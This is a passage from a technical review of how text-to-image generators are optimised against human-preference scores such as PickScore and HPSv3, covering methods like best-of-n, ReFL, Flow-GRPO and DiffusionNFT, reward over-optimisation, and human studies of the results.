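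The general-purpose models also had the advantage of seeing both images at once, whereas PickScore and HPS score each image alone. *VIEScore2* (2026) reports results on Multimodal RewardBench 2 for general-purpose models that scored each image separately. GPT-5.6-terra reached 61.4%, while Qwen3-VL-8B reached 56.6%, slightly below PickScore's 57.4% in the same comparison. When Qwen3-VL-8B compared the two images directly, Hu and colleagues measured 59.4% and Kan and colleagues 61.2%. Many training methods need a separate score for each image, so accuracy in direct comparison may overstate how useful a general-purpose model would be as a reward.

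### Pairs from the same generator

Training a generator, or picking the best of its outputs, involves comparing images from that same generator. Flow-GRPO, for example, compares each image only with others generated for the same prompt. A score that reliably ranks Imagen 4 above Stable Diffusion 3.5 doesn't help with this unless it also ranks good Imagen 4 images above mediocre ones.

Hu and colleagues found that judges agree with people less often when both items in a pair come from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro matched human preference on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. Qwen3-VL-32B dropped from 71.0% to 59.1%, a gap of about 12 points. The breakdown covers only the five best general-purpose judges, so it doesn't include PickScore. If PickScore had the same 12-point gap, its overall 58.6% would correspond to about 53% or 54% on same-generator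 pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The HPSv3++ project collected new preferences on images from a single recent generator, Qwen-Image, which produced six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and worst of the six, once for how well the images followed the prompt and once for how they looked. The researchers used one generator so that the pairs would match the comparisons made during training. They also feared that pairs with a large gap in generator quality would encourage reward hacking. A preference model can get such pairs right from the general look of the better generator's images, regardless of the quality of the particular image.

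### How a preference model ages

A preference model learns from people's choices among images made by the generators available at the time. PickScore's training images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early versions of Stable Diffusion XL and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hu and colleagues give training on images from older generators as a plausible reason why older preference models do poorly on their benchmark.

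*HPSv3++* looked for signs that HPSv3 was becoming outdated, since it was trained mostly on images from older generators and on none from Qwen-Image. The standard deviation of HPSv3's scores among images made from the same prompt fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.07 between two images' scores predicts that people choose the higher-scoring one 74% of the time, and a gap of 0.82 predicts 69%.

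A narrow spread of rewards can make training noisier. Some reinforcement learning methods divide the rewards within each group by their spread, so when the real differences are tiny, random errors are magnified too. For this reason, Kan and colleagues ignored any group whose spread fell below a threshold when they used such a method to train their own preference model.

The shrinking spread is ambiguous, however, because images for the same prompt also grow more alike during reinforcement learning, so even a perfect preference model would give them closer scores. A retraining test provides clearer evidence because it changed the preference model while keeping the type of image fixed. Before retraining, HPSv3's average spread was 2.79 on images from Qwen-Image and 3.53 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images were in its training data. Training it on the new Qwen-Image pairs roughly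 doubled the spread on Qwen-Image, to 5.63, but raised the spread on Stable Diffusion 1.5 only slightly, to 3.65.

The spread of the finished HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67 during reinforcement learning. The researchers intended this increase, because their training objective rewards a wide spread on unlabelled images. The model also receives the current stage of reinforcement learning as an input. When they changed only this input and kept the Qwen-Image pictures fixed, the spread grew from 0.99 to 1.21. Multiplying every score by the same number above 1 widens the spread without changing the order of the images, so a wider spread doesn't show that a model ranks them more accurately.

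Accuracy is better evidence, and HPSv3++ was more accurate than HPSv3. It scored 86.7% on HPSv3's test set, compared with 76.9% for HPSv3, and 76.3% on the original GenAI-Bench, compared with 70.8%. On the new Qwen-Image pairs, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 79.1% for appearance and from 73.3% to 88.1% for following the prompt. In a user study of generators trained against the two models, participants also favoured those trained against HPSv3++.

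These gains are harder to interpret because the test pairs come from filtered data. The researchers discarded a human label whenever both HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B disagreed with it. They also removed bad prompts, and the two steps together cut the new data by nearly a third. Accuracy on the test pairs is therefore probably higher than it would be on everything people judged.

The ten-point gain on HPSv3's test set came entirely from a second stage of training, in which the model learned, among other things, to rank images from different generators. If many of the test pairs compare different generators, as is common in such datasets, part of the gain may come from recognising the generator. But accuracy also rose in the second stage on the new test pairs, which all come from one generator, Qwen-Image.

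Preference models also become outdated more slowly if their developers keep collecting votes. Ban and colleagues built their model from votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on a public leaderboard that keeps adding new generators.

### What accuracy leaves out

A judge's accuracy is some guide to its usefulness when optimisation is light. Hu and colleagues had seven general-purpose judges each pick the best of eight outputs from the same generator. Judges with higher benchmark accuracy picked outputs that did better on separate tests, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and generator. Those tests used their own metrics, not new human votes. When GPT-5 picked the outputs, the image generator FLUX's score rose from 73% to 79%.

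A preference model can get better at predicting people's choices while getting worse at judging whether an image matches its description, which it needs to do to serve as a reward. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* describes a test that pairs one image with a correct description and a wrong one, which might swap two objects' colours or change how many there are. Because the image is the same, only its match with the words counts. PickScore got 51.7% and 50.6% on two tests of spatial relations, where chance is 50%. HPSv3 predicted people's choices 10.2 points better than the general-purpose model it started from, but did 12.9 points worse on these tests of visual understanding.

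Accuracy also ignores the size of errors. Scoring the worse of two images higher counts as one mistake, whether its lead is 0.2 points or 5, but the size of the lead matters greatly in optimisation. With β = 1, a lead of 0.2 multiplies the base model's odds of producing the worse image rather than the better one by 1.2, while a lead of 5 multiplies them by 148.

Errors that are always in the same direction are a particular problem because they don't cancel out over many prompts. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.35 between HPSv3's scores for real portrait photographs and ratings of how beautiful the faces are. In another set of portraits, a label for attractiveness predicted the score better than any other facial attribute. When both images in a test pair show similarly attractive faces, this bias has little effect on which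 one scores higher, so it may barely reduce the model's accuracy. But a generator trained on the score can still raise its score by beautifying every face.

Finally, the usual test pairs contain few of the images that heavy optimisation produces. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-Image against reward models that output a single number, the reward kept rising while the pictures got visibly worse, judging by the sample images. Ban and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.2-dev on their preference model alone. Although that model was trained on five million votes, its score kept rising after image quality had levelled off and begun to fall. Even the best version from that run won only 51% of comparisons with the base model, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

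## How is a generator optimised against a preference score?

A developer can raise a preference score without changing the generator, by choosing among its images or adjusting the noise they start from. The developer can also go further and retrain the generator to make all its images score higher. How strongly any method optimises the score depends on both its design and how long it runs.

Some methods need only the score. Others need its gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel value rose slightly. PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so software can compute their gradients exactly, but a checklist of yes-or-no questions has no usable gradient.

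### Best-of-n

Best-of-n draws n images for a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest. The generator stays the same, but the images that reach the user no longer follow its distribution. Their KL divergence from the base model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation replaces each image's score with its rank u among all the images the base model could make for the prompt, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The best of n images ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single random image has density 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the ratio of the new density to the old one. The KL divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected images. The average of log u over those images is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This assumes that no two images have the same score, and ties make the divergence smaller.

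The divergence is 0.6 nats for n = 4, 3.2 for n = 64 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. The score also rises more slowly as n grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 64 about 2.3 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ is never greater than n, so best-of-n makes no image more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. This limits the damage from a flawed score. In the earlier example of an overrated texture, best-of-64 would return a textured image about 6% of the time, compared with 96% for the penalised objective with β = 0.5.

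The main drawback is that every delivered image needs its own set of candidates, which means 64 generations and 64 scorings when n = 64. Xu and colleagues used best-of-64 to show which images different scores rank highest, but considered it too computationally demanding for practical use and developed a training method instead.

### Optimising the starting noise

The starting noise largely determines how good an image turns out, so a developer can search for better noise instead of drawing it at random. In *ReNO*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024) start from random noise ε and repeatedly apply

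ε ← ε + η ∇_ε [K(ε) + Σ λᵢ Rᵢ(x, G(ε, x))]

G(ε, x) is the image the generator makes from noise ε and prompt x, and η is the step size. The Rᵢ are four scores, HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and the CLIP score, with weights λᵢ. Combining them makes it harder to exploit the flaws of any one score. The method uses ∇_ε, the gradient with respect to the noise, so the scores must be differentiable.

The term K(ε) keeps the noise realistic:

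K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2

Here d is the number of values in the noise vector ε, and ‖ε‖ is its length. K is highest when the length is √(d − 1), which is close to the typical length of random noise. For 16,384 values, that is about 128. But K doesn't depend on the direction of the noise, so noise with an unusual pattern can still have a high K if its length is right.

A gradient computed through dozens of denoising steps can explode or vanish. Eyring and colleagues avoid this by using generators that make an image in a single step. Optimising the noise for one image takes 20 to 50 seconds, with at most 50 updates, compared with 10 to 40 minutes for earlier methods that used multi-step generators.

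The researchers stop before the highest possible score, since that could produce images that exploit the scores. They also argue that a generator with frozen weights should keep producing normal images as long as the noise stays realistic. To illustrate this, they rewarded a picture of a car for having more of one colour and less of the others. The car changed colour first, then the background began to change, but the picture did not turn into a solid block of colour. This is only an illustration, and a colour target is much simpler than a preference score.

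### Backpropagating the score into the generator

Training the generator's weights, θ, moves most of the cost into a single training run. The most direct method is gradient ascent:

θ ← θ + η ∇_θ r(x, y)

where y is the image that the generator makes with weights θ. The gradient combines how the score changes with each pixel and how each pixel changes with the weights. With PickScore, each update changes the pixels in a way that moves the image's embedding towards the prompt's.

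Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, applies the gradient at one late denoising step. They had the generator predict the finished image directly at each of 40 steps. ImageReward gave all the early predictions low scores, but after step 30 its scores usually separated good images from bad ones. ReFL therefore runs the generator to a random step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and sends the gradient back through that step only. Between these updates, it trains on real captioned images with the original pre-training loss, which helps keep the generator close to the base model.

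Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, scored the finished image instead. Their method, DRaFT, originally sent the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps. To save memory, they stored only the input to each step and recomputed the rest. They also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them.

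Sending the gradient through fewer steps worked better. Gradients tended to explode over long chains, and using only the last step gave the best score for a given amount of computing. Xu and colleagues had found last-step training very unstable, but in Clark and colleagues' tests it slightly outperformed ReFL. Another variant makes several copies of the finished image, adds noise to each, removes the noise and combines the gradients. With two copies, this roughly doubled the speed of learning with about 10% more computing.

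The gradient passes through only the last step, but the same weights act at every step, so training changes the whole process. When Clark and colleagues switched on the trained LoRA weights only near the end of generation, the images changed substantially only if the weights were active for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

Basic DRaFT has no penalty for moving away from the base model, but after training a developer can multiply the LoRA matrices by a number below 1 to get a generator between the base model and the trained one. DRaFT also can't use rewards without gradients, such as rules or rankings, as Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*.

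### Policy gradients

Policy gradients don't require a differentiable score. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) treat denoising as a sequence of actions. At step t, the generator receives the prompt x and a noisy image y_t, and its action is to sample a slightly cleaner image y_(t−1). It receives a reward only once the image y₀ is finished.

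The exact probability of a whole image is impractical to compute, but each step draws from a bell-shaped distribution with a known mean and variance, so the probability of each action is easy to compute. Their method, DDPO, changes the weights in the direction

Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(y_(t−1) | y_t, x) · r(x, y₀)

averaged over many images. This raises the probability of the steps that led to high-scoring images. The score is only a multiplier, so any number will do. Black and colleagues even rewarded images for compressing into small files.

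The weakness is that every step gets the same reward, whether or not it helped. If one bad step ruins an image, the good steps get the same low reward. Averaging out this noise takes many images.

To get more than one update from each batch, DDPO multiplies the reward by the ratio of each action's current probability to its probability when the image was made. Clipping this ratio limits how much the generator can change before it makes a new batch, but not how much it can change over many batches.

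Liu and colleagues extended this approach to flow matching in Flow-GRPO. Flow-matching generators normally add no randomness after the starting noise, so each step has only one possible outcome and there are no probabilities to adjust. Flow-GRPO adds noise at every step and corrects the step's direction to keep the overall distribution of images the same. According to *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), another method, DanceGRPO, makes the same change.

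For each step of each image, Flow-GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β · KL(p_θ ‖ p_base)

Here ρ is the probability ratio that DDPO also uses, ε is now the clipping limit, and A is the advantage, which measures how an image's score compares with the others in its group. If ε were 0.2, raising the probability of a good action by more than 20% would not increase the objective further. The KL term directly penalises distance from the base model, and at each step it reduces to a scaled squared difference between the two generators' predictions. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01 when they trained on PickScore.

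The training used 24 A800 GPUs. Cutting the denoising steps from 40 to 10 during training made it more than four times faster. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but the final score was just as high because the method only needs to compare images within a group. The trained generator still uses 40 steps when it makes images for users.

### How normalisation magnifies small differences

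In GRPO, the advantage of image i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four images score 22.00, 22.01, 22.02 and 22.03. The mean is 22.015, and the standard deviation is 0.0112. The advantages are therefore −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34.

Four images that scored 20, 21, 22 and 23 would have exactly the same advantages, so GRPO would push the generator just as hard. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance that people prefer the highest-scoring image to the lowest-scoring one would be 95%, compared with 50.7% in the original case.

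Wang and colleagues call this the illusory advantage. They show that, without the clipping and the KL term, dividing by the group's standard deviation σ multiplies the whole update by 1/σ. With σ = 0.0112, the update is 89 times what it would be without the division. The squared advantages in a group average 1 whatever the spread of the scores, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear difference, but no more.

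The resulting pushes tend to cancel out over many prompts if the small differences are random, but they add up if the score has a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for saturated colours. Wang and colleagues trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO and found that HPSv2 led to oversaturated images and UnifiedReward, another preference model, to unnaturally dark ones. Based on how the sample images looked, they attribute these failures to the illusory advantage. But both scores may have had biases strong enough to cause the failures without the division, and these runs don't show which explanation is right.

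### DiffusionNFT

DiffusionNFT doesn't need to compute the probability of each denoising step. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, start by generating several images per prompt and converting each score to a weight between 0 and 1:

w = ½ + ½ · clip((r − group mean)/Z, −1, 1)

Z can be the standard deviation of scores across all prompts instead of within one group. If Z is 1, the four images above get nearly equal weights of 0.4925, 0.4975, 0.5025 and 0.5075. The illusory advantage therefore depends on how a developer scales the scores, and reinforcement learning can avoid it.

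The next step resembles ordinary pre-training. The method adds noise to a finished image, and the generator predicts the direction v between the image and the noise. Let v_old be the prediction of the generator that made the image and v_θ the prediction of the one in training. DiffusionNFT forms a positive prediction and an implicit negative one:

v⁺ = (1 − b)·v_old + b·v_θ

v⁻ = (1 + b)·v_old − b·v_θ

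and minimises

loss = w‖v⁺ − v‖² + (1 − w)‖v⁻ − v‖²

The number b is a setting, and smaller values change the generator more. The two predictions lie at equal distances on opposite sides of v_old. If an image has weight 1, training moves v_θ towards the direction that would reproduce it. If the weight is 0, training moves v⁻ towards that direction, which moves v_θ away from it. At the start of a round, when v_θ equals v_old, the strength of the push is proportional to 2w − 1, so an image with an average score, which has weight ½, exerts no push.

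Zheng and colleagues found that training without the negative part led to collapse. The method needs only finished images and their scores, so developers can use any sampler and don't have to store the intermediate steps. In four direct comparisons, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. One benchmark, GenEval, uses object detectors to check whether images contain what the prompt describes. DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 on GenEval within 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO took more than 5,000 to reach 0.95.

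Zheng and colleagues' algorithm doesn't penalise distance from the base model. The generator that makes the images follows the trained one gradually, which slows the change but doesn't limit how far both can drift.

Fan and colleagues analyse how such drift adds up in a simpler method, reward-weighted training. In each round, the generator learns from its own images, weighted by exp(τr), where τ sets how strongly the score counts. If every round works perfectly, the generator after k rounds makes each image in proportion to

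p_base(y|x) · exp(kτ · r(x, y))

This is the exact solution of the penalised objective with β = 1/(kτ). With τ = 1, ten rounds (k = 10) have the same effect as β = 0.1. Fan and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared difference between the trained generator's predictions and the base model's.

### Direct preference optimisation on scored pairs

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a generator on pairs of outputs, one chosen and one rejected. Solving the exact solution for the score gives r = β log(p/p_base) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels the prompt term and gives the loss

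loss = −log S(β log[p(y_w|x)/p_base(y_w|x)] − β log[p(y_l|x)/p_base(y_l|x)])

where S(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), y_w is the chosen output and y_l the rejected one. The base model is part of the formula, and β sets how strongly the loss discourages moving away from it.

When people choose the winner in each pair, as they usually do, DPO needs no separate preference model. But a preference score can also label the pairs. Liu and colleagues tested this with PickScore, using the highest-scoring image in each group as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser. Training this way doesn't require the score's gradient. The labels don't record the size of the gap between scores, so a pair scoring 22.03 and 22.00 counts as much as one scoring 25 and 20.

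A developer can generate and label the pairs once and reuse them throughout training, which takes relatively little compute. Liu and colleagues also tried an online version, where the generator that makes the pairs is updated every 40 training steps. This raised PickScore more than using fixed pairs did, but less than Flow-GRPO did. Very small values of β could make training collapse. These results compare gains in PickScore and don't measure how much people like the images.

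For diffusion models, DPO can only approximate the probabilities in this loss. Zheng and colleagues argue that such approximations introduce a systematic bias, and they designed DiffusionNFT to avoid it.

| Method | Needs the score's gradient? | What keeps outputs near the base model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | Frozen generator; no image becomes more than n times as likely | n generations for every delivered image |
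| Noise optimisation (ReNO) | Yes | Frozen generator, a term for realistic noise, few updates | 20 to 50 seconds per image |
| Backpropagation (ReFL, DRaFT) | Yes | Pre-training loss in ReFL; optional LoRA scaling in DRaFT | Training run, with extra memory for gradients |
| Policy gradients (DDPO, Flow-GRPO) | No | Clipping limits each update; Flow-GRPO adds a KL penalty | Many images per prompt and stored denoising steps |
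| DiffusionNFT | No | Gradual updates, but no fixed limit on drift | Many images per prompt, but no stored denoising steps |
| DPO on scored pairs | No | Comparison with the base model inside the loss | One set of labelled pairs, or repeated generation online |

### Do gradients exploit a score faster?

Researchers often suspect, with good reason, that methods using the score's gradient exploit the score's flaws faster than policy gradients do. A policy gradient method receives one number per image and can reinforce only what the generator already produces. The score's gradient gives a direction of change for every pixel, so it can lead the generator to changes that random sampling would almost never find.

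Clark and colleagues provide the main experimental support. On prompts naming 45 common animals, DRaFT raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, which needed 50,000 scored images to reach 7.4 on a scale of 1 to 10. With longer training, outputs collapsed into very similar high-scoring images.

In another experiment, they trained a generator to make pictures of bears, dogs and mice that an image classifier would label as cats. The classifier relied heavily on texture, and training with gradients exploited this weakness. The animals took on cat-like textures but mostly kept their shapes.

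A faster rise in score doesn't necessarily mean faster exploitation. If DRaFT reaches a score of 7.4 sooner than DDPO and its images are as good at that score, it is more efficient. Clark and colleagues' speed comparison doesn't show whether the images are as good. A fair test would be to train a model with each method to the same score, or to the same KL divergence from the base model, and ask people to compare the images.

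Policy-gradient methods can also exploit a score, even though they don't use its gradient. Flow-GRPO produced both Wang and colleagues' oversaturated images and the near-identical pictures that Liu and colleagues got when they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty. The 200-fold gap reflects the methods of 2023. DiffusionNFT has since made training without the score's gradient much more efficient, so any safety that came from slow training is probably shrinking.

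For a given score and β, the penalised objective has the same best solution whatever the algorithm. Algorithms differ in how quickly they approach that solution, what they produce along the way and whether they include the penalty at all. The evidence therefore supports that using gradients raises a score faster, but doesn't establish that it does more damage for the same gain in score.

### Methods in use in late 2026

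Recent research on image generators mostly uses methods that don't need the score's gradient. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT to train FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, and their results appeared on Arena's public leaderboard in September 2026. They name DiffusionNFT and Flow-GRPO as recent methods for this kind of training and list several variants of GRPO, including MixGRPO, which adds noise at only some of the denoising steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (October 2026) covers GRPO, its predecessor PPO, and methods that learn from preference pairs.

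Researchers are still extending both approaches. *OP-GRPO* (2026) adapts GRPO to learn from images made by earlier versions of the generator, correcting for the difference in probabilities between versions. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to generators that predict the average direction over a longer stretch of denoising, which lets them make images in very few steps. Backpropagation remains an option when the score is differentiable, and SRPO, the 2025 method that steers scores with control words, uses it. These methods are current in open research, but companies that keep their training methods private may use others.

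## Do people prefer the images that optimisation produces?

The direct test of an optimised generator is whether people choose its images over the base model's more than half the time. *Arena-T2I Hard* notes that papers on training image generators typically report an easier measure, either the score used in training or a benchmark that measures the same quality. When researchers do ask people, they sometimes compare one optimised generator with another, as in the user studies of HPSv3++ and of Ba and colleagues' combined score. A win in such a comparison doesn't show that either generator beats the base model.

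Several studies allow a comparison with the base model. In each, the team that ran the human test had also developed the score, the training method or both.

### Selecting the best of many images

The clearest positive results come from best-of-n selection, which does not change the generator. Kirstain and colleagues tested it in 2023 on 100 prompts from users of their web application. For each prompt, they made 100 images with Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They combined five starting noises with 20 prompt templates, most of which added phrases such as "award-winning". The researchers then selected the image with the highest PickScore, and their friends and colleagues compared it with images selected in other ways.

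The judges preferred the image PickScore selected to a random image made from the unaltered prompt in 71.4% of comparisons, and to an image made with a randomly chosen template in 82.0%. The templates therefore seem to have made the average image worse, and PickScore's advantage can't simply come from adding flattering phrases to the prompt.

The judges also preferred PickScore's pick to CLIP-H's pick from the same 100 images in 71.3% of comparisons. PickScore is CLIP-H with further training on human choices, so this result isolates the effect of that training. The judges preferred PickScore's pick to that of the LAION aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, in 85.1% of comparisons.

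The conditions suited PickScore because Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 had supplied some of the images in PickScore's training data, and the test prompts came from the same application as that data. The test also used only 100 prompts, so the standard error on the 71% figure is about 4.5 points, although even the low end of the plausible range is well above 50%.

Xu and colleagues, who developed the rival model ImageReward, got nearly the same result with a different generator. In an appendix to the ImageReward paper, they generated 64 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used PickScore, the first HPS and ImageReward to select one each. Annotators ranked the selected images together with ordinary images from the same generator. On prompts from real users, the images selected with PickScore beat the ordinary ones 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for HPS and 73.3% for ImageReward.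 On a benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts, the three figures were between 69% and 74%.

In another test, Xu and colleagues used each score to pick the top three from 9, 25 or 64 existing images, and three annotators ranked the picks. ImageReward's picks beat random ones 77.1% of the time on average and beat CLIP's 69.3% of the time. The scores and generators are old, and selection may help less with newer generators. Still, in two teams' tests of three scores, people usually preferred the selected image.

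### Why fine-tuning on the same scores gained less

Xu and colleagues also used each of the three scores to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 with their ReFL method, which sends the score's gradient back through one late denoising step. People still preferred the results to the base model's images, but only narrowly. The table gives the win rates on real user prompts and each set's average ImageReward score. The base model's average was 0.11.

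| Score optimised | Best of 64: win rate with people | Best of 64: average ImageReward | ReFL: win rate with people | ReFL: average ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 67.2% | 0.63 | 52.9% | 0.47 |
| PickScore | 72.2% | 0.70 | 56.9% | 0.46 |
| ImageReward | 73.3% | 1.34 | 58.4% | 0.61 |

One reason for the difference is that fine-tuning raised the score less. When Xu and colleagues optimised ImageReward, selection raised the average score by 1.23 points and fine-tuning raised it by 0.50. If the Bradley–Terry formula held for these averages, people would choose the selected images 77% of the time and the fine-tuned generator's images 62% of the time. People actually chose each about four percentage points less often, so the scores slightly overstated how much people would prefer the optimised images.

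The size of the gain explains the results for HPS and PickScore less well. Neither method had optimised ImageReward, so it is a held-out score in those rows. People preferred the selected images more often than the gains in ImageReward predict, and the fine-tuned generators' images less often. The selected images gained 0.52 and 0.60 points, which predicts win rates of 63% and 65%, but the actual rates were 67% and 72%. The fine-tuned generators' images gained 0.37 and 0.36 points, which predicts 59% for both, but the actual rates were 53% and 57%.

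A plausible explanation is that selection returns images the original generator could have made, which limits the damage from a flawed score. Fine-tuning alters the weights used to generate every image, and it can introduce changes that don't show up in any of the scores.

Selection is also easier, because it generates 64 images for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. ReFL has to find a single change to the weights that helps across all prompts, and the user then receives one random image, which may be poor. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same total compute over the generator's lifetime, but Xu and colleagues didn't attempt that.

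### Training on one overall score

ReFL was fairly cautious because it mixed the reward with the original pre-training loss. Other ways of training on ImageReward did worse. Xu and colleagues had people rank images from several methods on 466 prompts from real users, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the base model for every method. ReFL won 58.8% of comparisons with the base model. Dataset filtering, which trains the generator on high-scoring images and attaches the words "Weird image" to low-scoring ones, won 55.2%. Reward weighting, which gives higher-scoring images more weight in training, won 39.5%.

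The most striking decline came from RAFT. In each round of this method, the generator made ten images for each of 10,000 prompts, then trained on the 10,000 images that ImageReward ranked highest. Its win rate against the base model fell from 49.9% after one round to 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

People would probably have liked the best of ten images chosen for them, but a generator trained on such choices for three rounds lost four out of five comparisons. Repeating the selection removes much of the protection it offers. If each round of training reproduced the selected images perfectly, one round could make an image up to ten times as likely as before, and three rounds could make it up to 1,000 times as likely. Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They note that RAFT had worked in its developers' own tests, and that their own prompts, which came from real users,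 were more varied and complex.

In 2025, Shen and colleagues tested newer methods on a much better generator, FLUX.1-dev. They trained it to raise its HPSv2.1 score, separately with ReFL, a version of DRaFT, DanceGRPO and their own method, Direct-Align. Direct-Align adds known noise to a finished image and uses that same noise to recover it, so it can apply the score at early, very noisy steps as well as late ones.

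Ten trained annotators and three experts evaluated images for 500 prompts, with five people judging each prompt. They rated realism, detail, aesthetics and fit to the prompt as excellent, good, pass or fail. An image counted as excellent overall only if it was excellent on all four. The share of images that met this standard was 5.3% for the base model, compared with 3.1% for ReFL, 3.7% for DanceGRPO, 3.9% for Direct-Align and 4.7% for DRaFT.

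All four methods raised the average HPSv2.1 score, from 0.289 for the base model to between 0.294 and 0.298. These scores are cosines. If the scale factor T is about 100, as in PickScore, ReFL's rise of 0.009 amounts to 0.9 points, and the Bradley–Terry formula would predict that people choose ReFL's images over the base model's 71% of the time. However, the annotators rated fewer images as excellent for ReFL than for the base model.

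None of the four methods produced more images that these judges considered excellent, although the score rose every time. The ratings don't establish that the images got worse, because on 500 prompts the gap between 5.3% and 3.1% is less than two standard errors, and the gap for DRaFT is negligible. The share of excellent images could also miss an improvement from "pass" to "good".

### Votes on generators trained on a single score

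The most recent human votes on this question come from *Arena-T2I Hard*, published in June 2026. The project trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on several rewards, mostly using Flow-GRPO's methods. Three versions each used a single preference score (PickScore, HPSv3 or ImageReward). Another used a weighted sum of those three and UnifiedReward. The project's own version combined PickScore with a checklist of yes-or-no questions about each prompt's requirements.

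People then compared images from the combined recipe with images from each of the other generators, using 300 prompts per pair, split evenly among easy, medium and hard. Voters saw the two images in random positions and had to choose one. Over 1,899 votes, the combined recipe won 64.1% of the time. It beat the base model in 55.9% of votes and the PickScore version in 56.2%.

Nobody voted directly between the single-score generators and the base model, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate from how each did against the combined recipe. The ImageReward version lost to the combined recipe by 95.5 to 4.5, or about 21 to 1, while the base model lost by only 1.27 to 1. The base model would therefore beat the ImageReward version by about 17 to 1, giving the ImageReward version a win rate of about 6%. The table gives the same estimate for each reward, next to the results from Gemini 3 Flash,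 a model judge that compared each generator directly with the base model.

| Reward | Votes won by the combined recipe (people) | Estimated win rate against the base model (people) | Win rate against the base model (Gemini 3 Flash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 56.2% | 50% | 52.2% |
| HPSv3 | 63.0% | 43% | 32.9% |
| Sum of four scores | 70.2% | 35% | 38.2% |
| ImageReward | 95.5% | 6% | 32.8% |

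The estimates assume that the generators' strengths lie on a single scale, which may not hold if people like them for different reasons. With about 300 votes per pair, the PickScore version's win rate against the base model could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. Training on PickScore alone may have helped or hurt a little, but there is no sign of the large improvement that selection achieved. The conclusion about ImageReward holds under any reasonable margin of error.

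ImageReward had produced a modest improvement in 2023, when Xu and colleagues used it with ReFL. *Arena-T2I Hard* used the same score on a much stronger base model, which left less for an old score to correct. It also trained for 1,000 steps with a different algorithm and without the pre-training loss. The two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered most. Because their results differed, though, any claim that a score is good or bad for training needs to specify the generator and how hard it was trained.

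Adding more preference scores didn't help either. Optimising the sum of four scores did worse with people than optimising PickScore alone, probably because the scores share biases that a sum reinforces. Another version was trained for three rounds on the best of eight images, chosen using both PickScore and the checklist, much like RAFT. It lost to the combined recipe in 64.9% of votes, which implies a win rate of about 41% against the base model.

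One result favours training on a single score. When the project repeated the experiment on FLUX.1-dev, Gemini 3 Flash chose the PickScore version over the base model in 60.8% of comparisons. No people voted on those images. The model judge had picked the same winner as the human voters in all six pairs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so its choices here are some evidence of what people would prefer. But the table shows that it can be badly wrong about the size of a difference, and training on PickScore alone may well improve some generators and not others.

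Most of the negative results come from teams promoting an alternative, who have less reason to make a rival method work well. Shen and colleagues, for instance, wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT. This bias can't explain all of the negative results, because people rated the team's own method, Direct-Align, no better than the base model.

### Rewarding particular qualities

Shen and colleagues then created SRPO by changing what Direct-Align rewarded. SRPO steers a score with control words such as "Realistic photo". They kept HPSv2.1 as the underlying score and FLUX.1-dev as the base model. In the same evaluation, the share of images rated excellent overall rose from 5.3% for the base model to 29.4% for SRPO. The share rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%, and for aesthetics from 9.8% to 40.5%.

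SRPO pleased the judges even though its average on the ordinary HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289, the same as the base model's. Four other methods had raised this score without pleasing the judges. SRPO did raise a narrower proxy reward, the difference between the "Realistic photo" and "CG Render" scores, which is close to what it optimised. That difference rose from 0.463 to 0.505, and the gain carried over to the judges' preferences.

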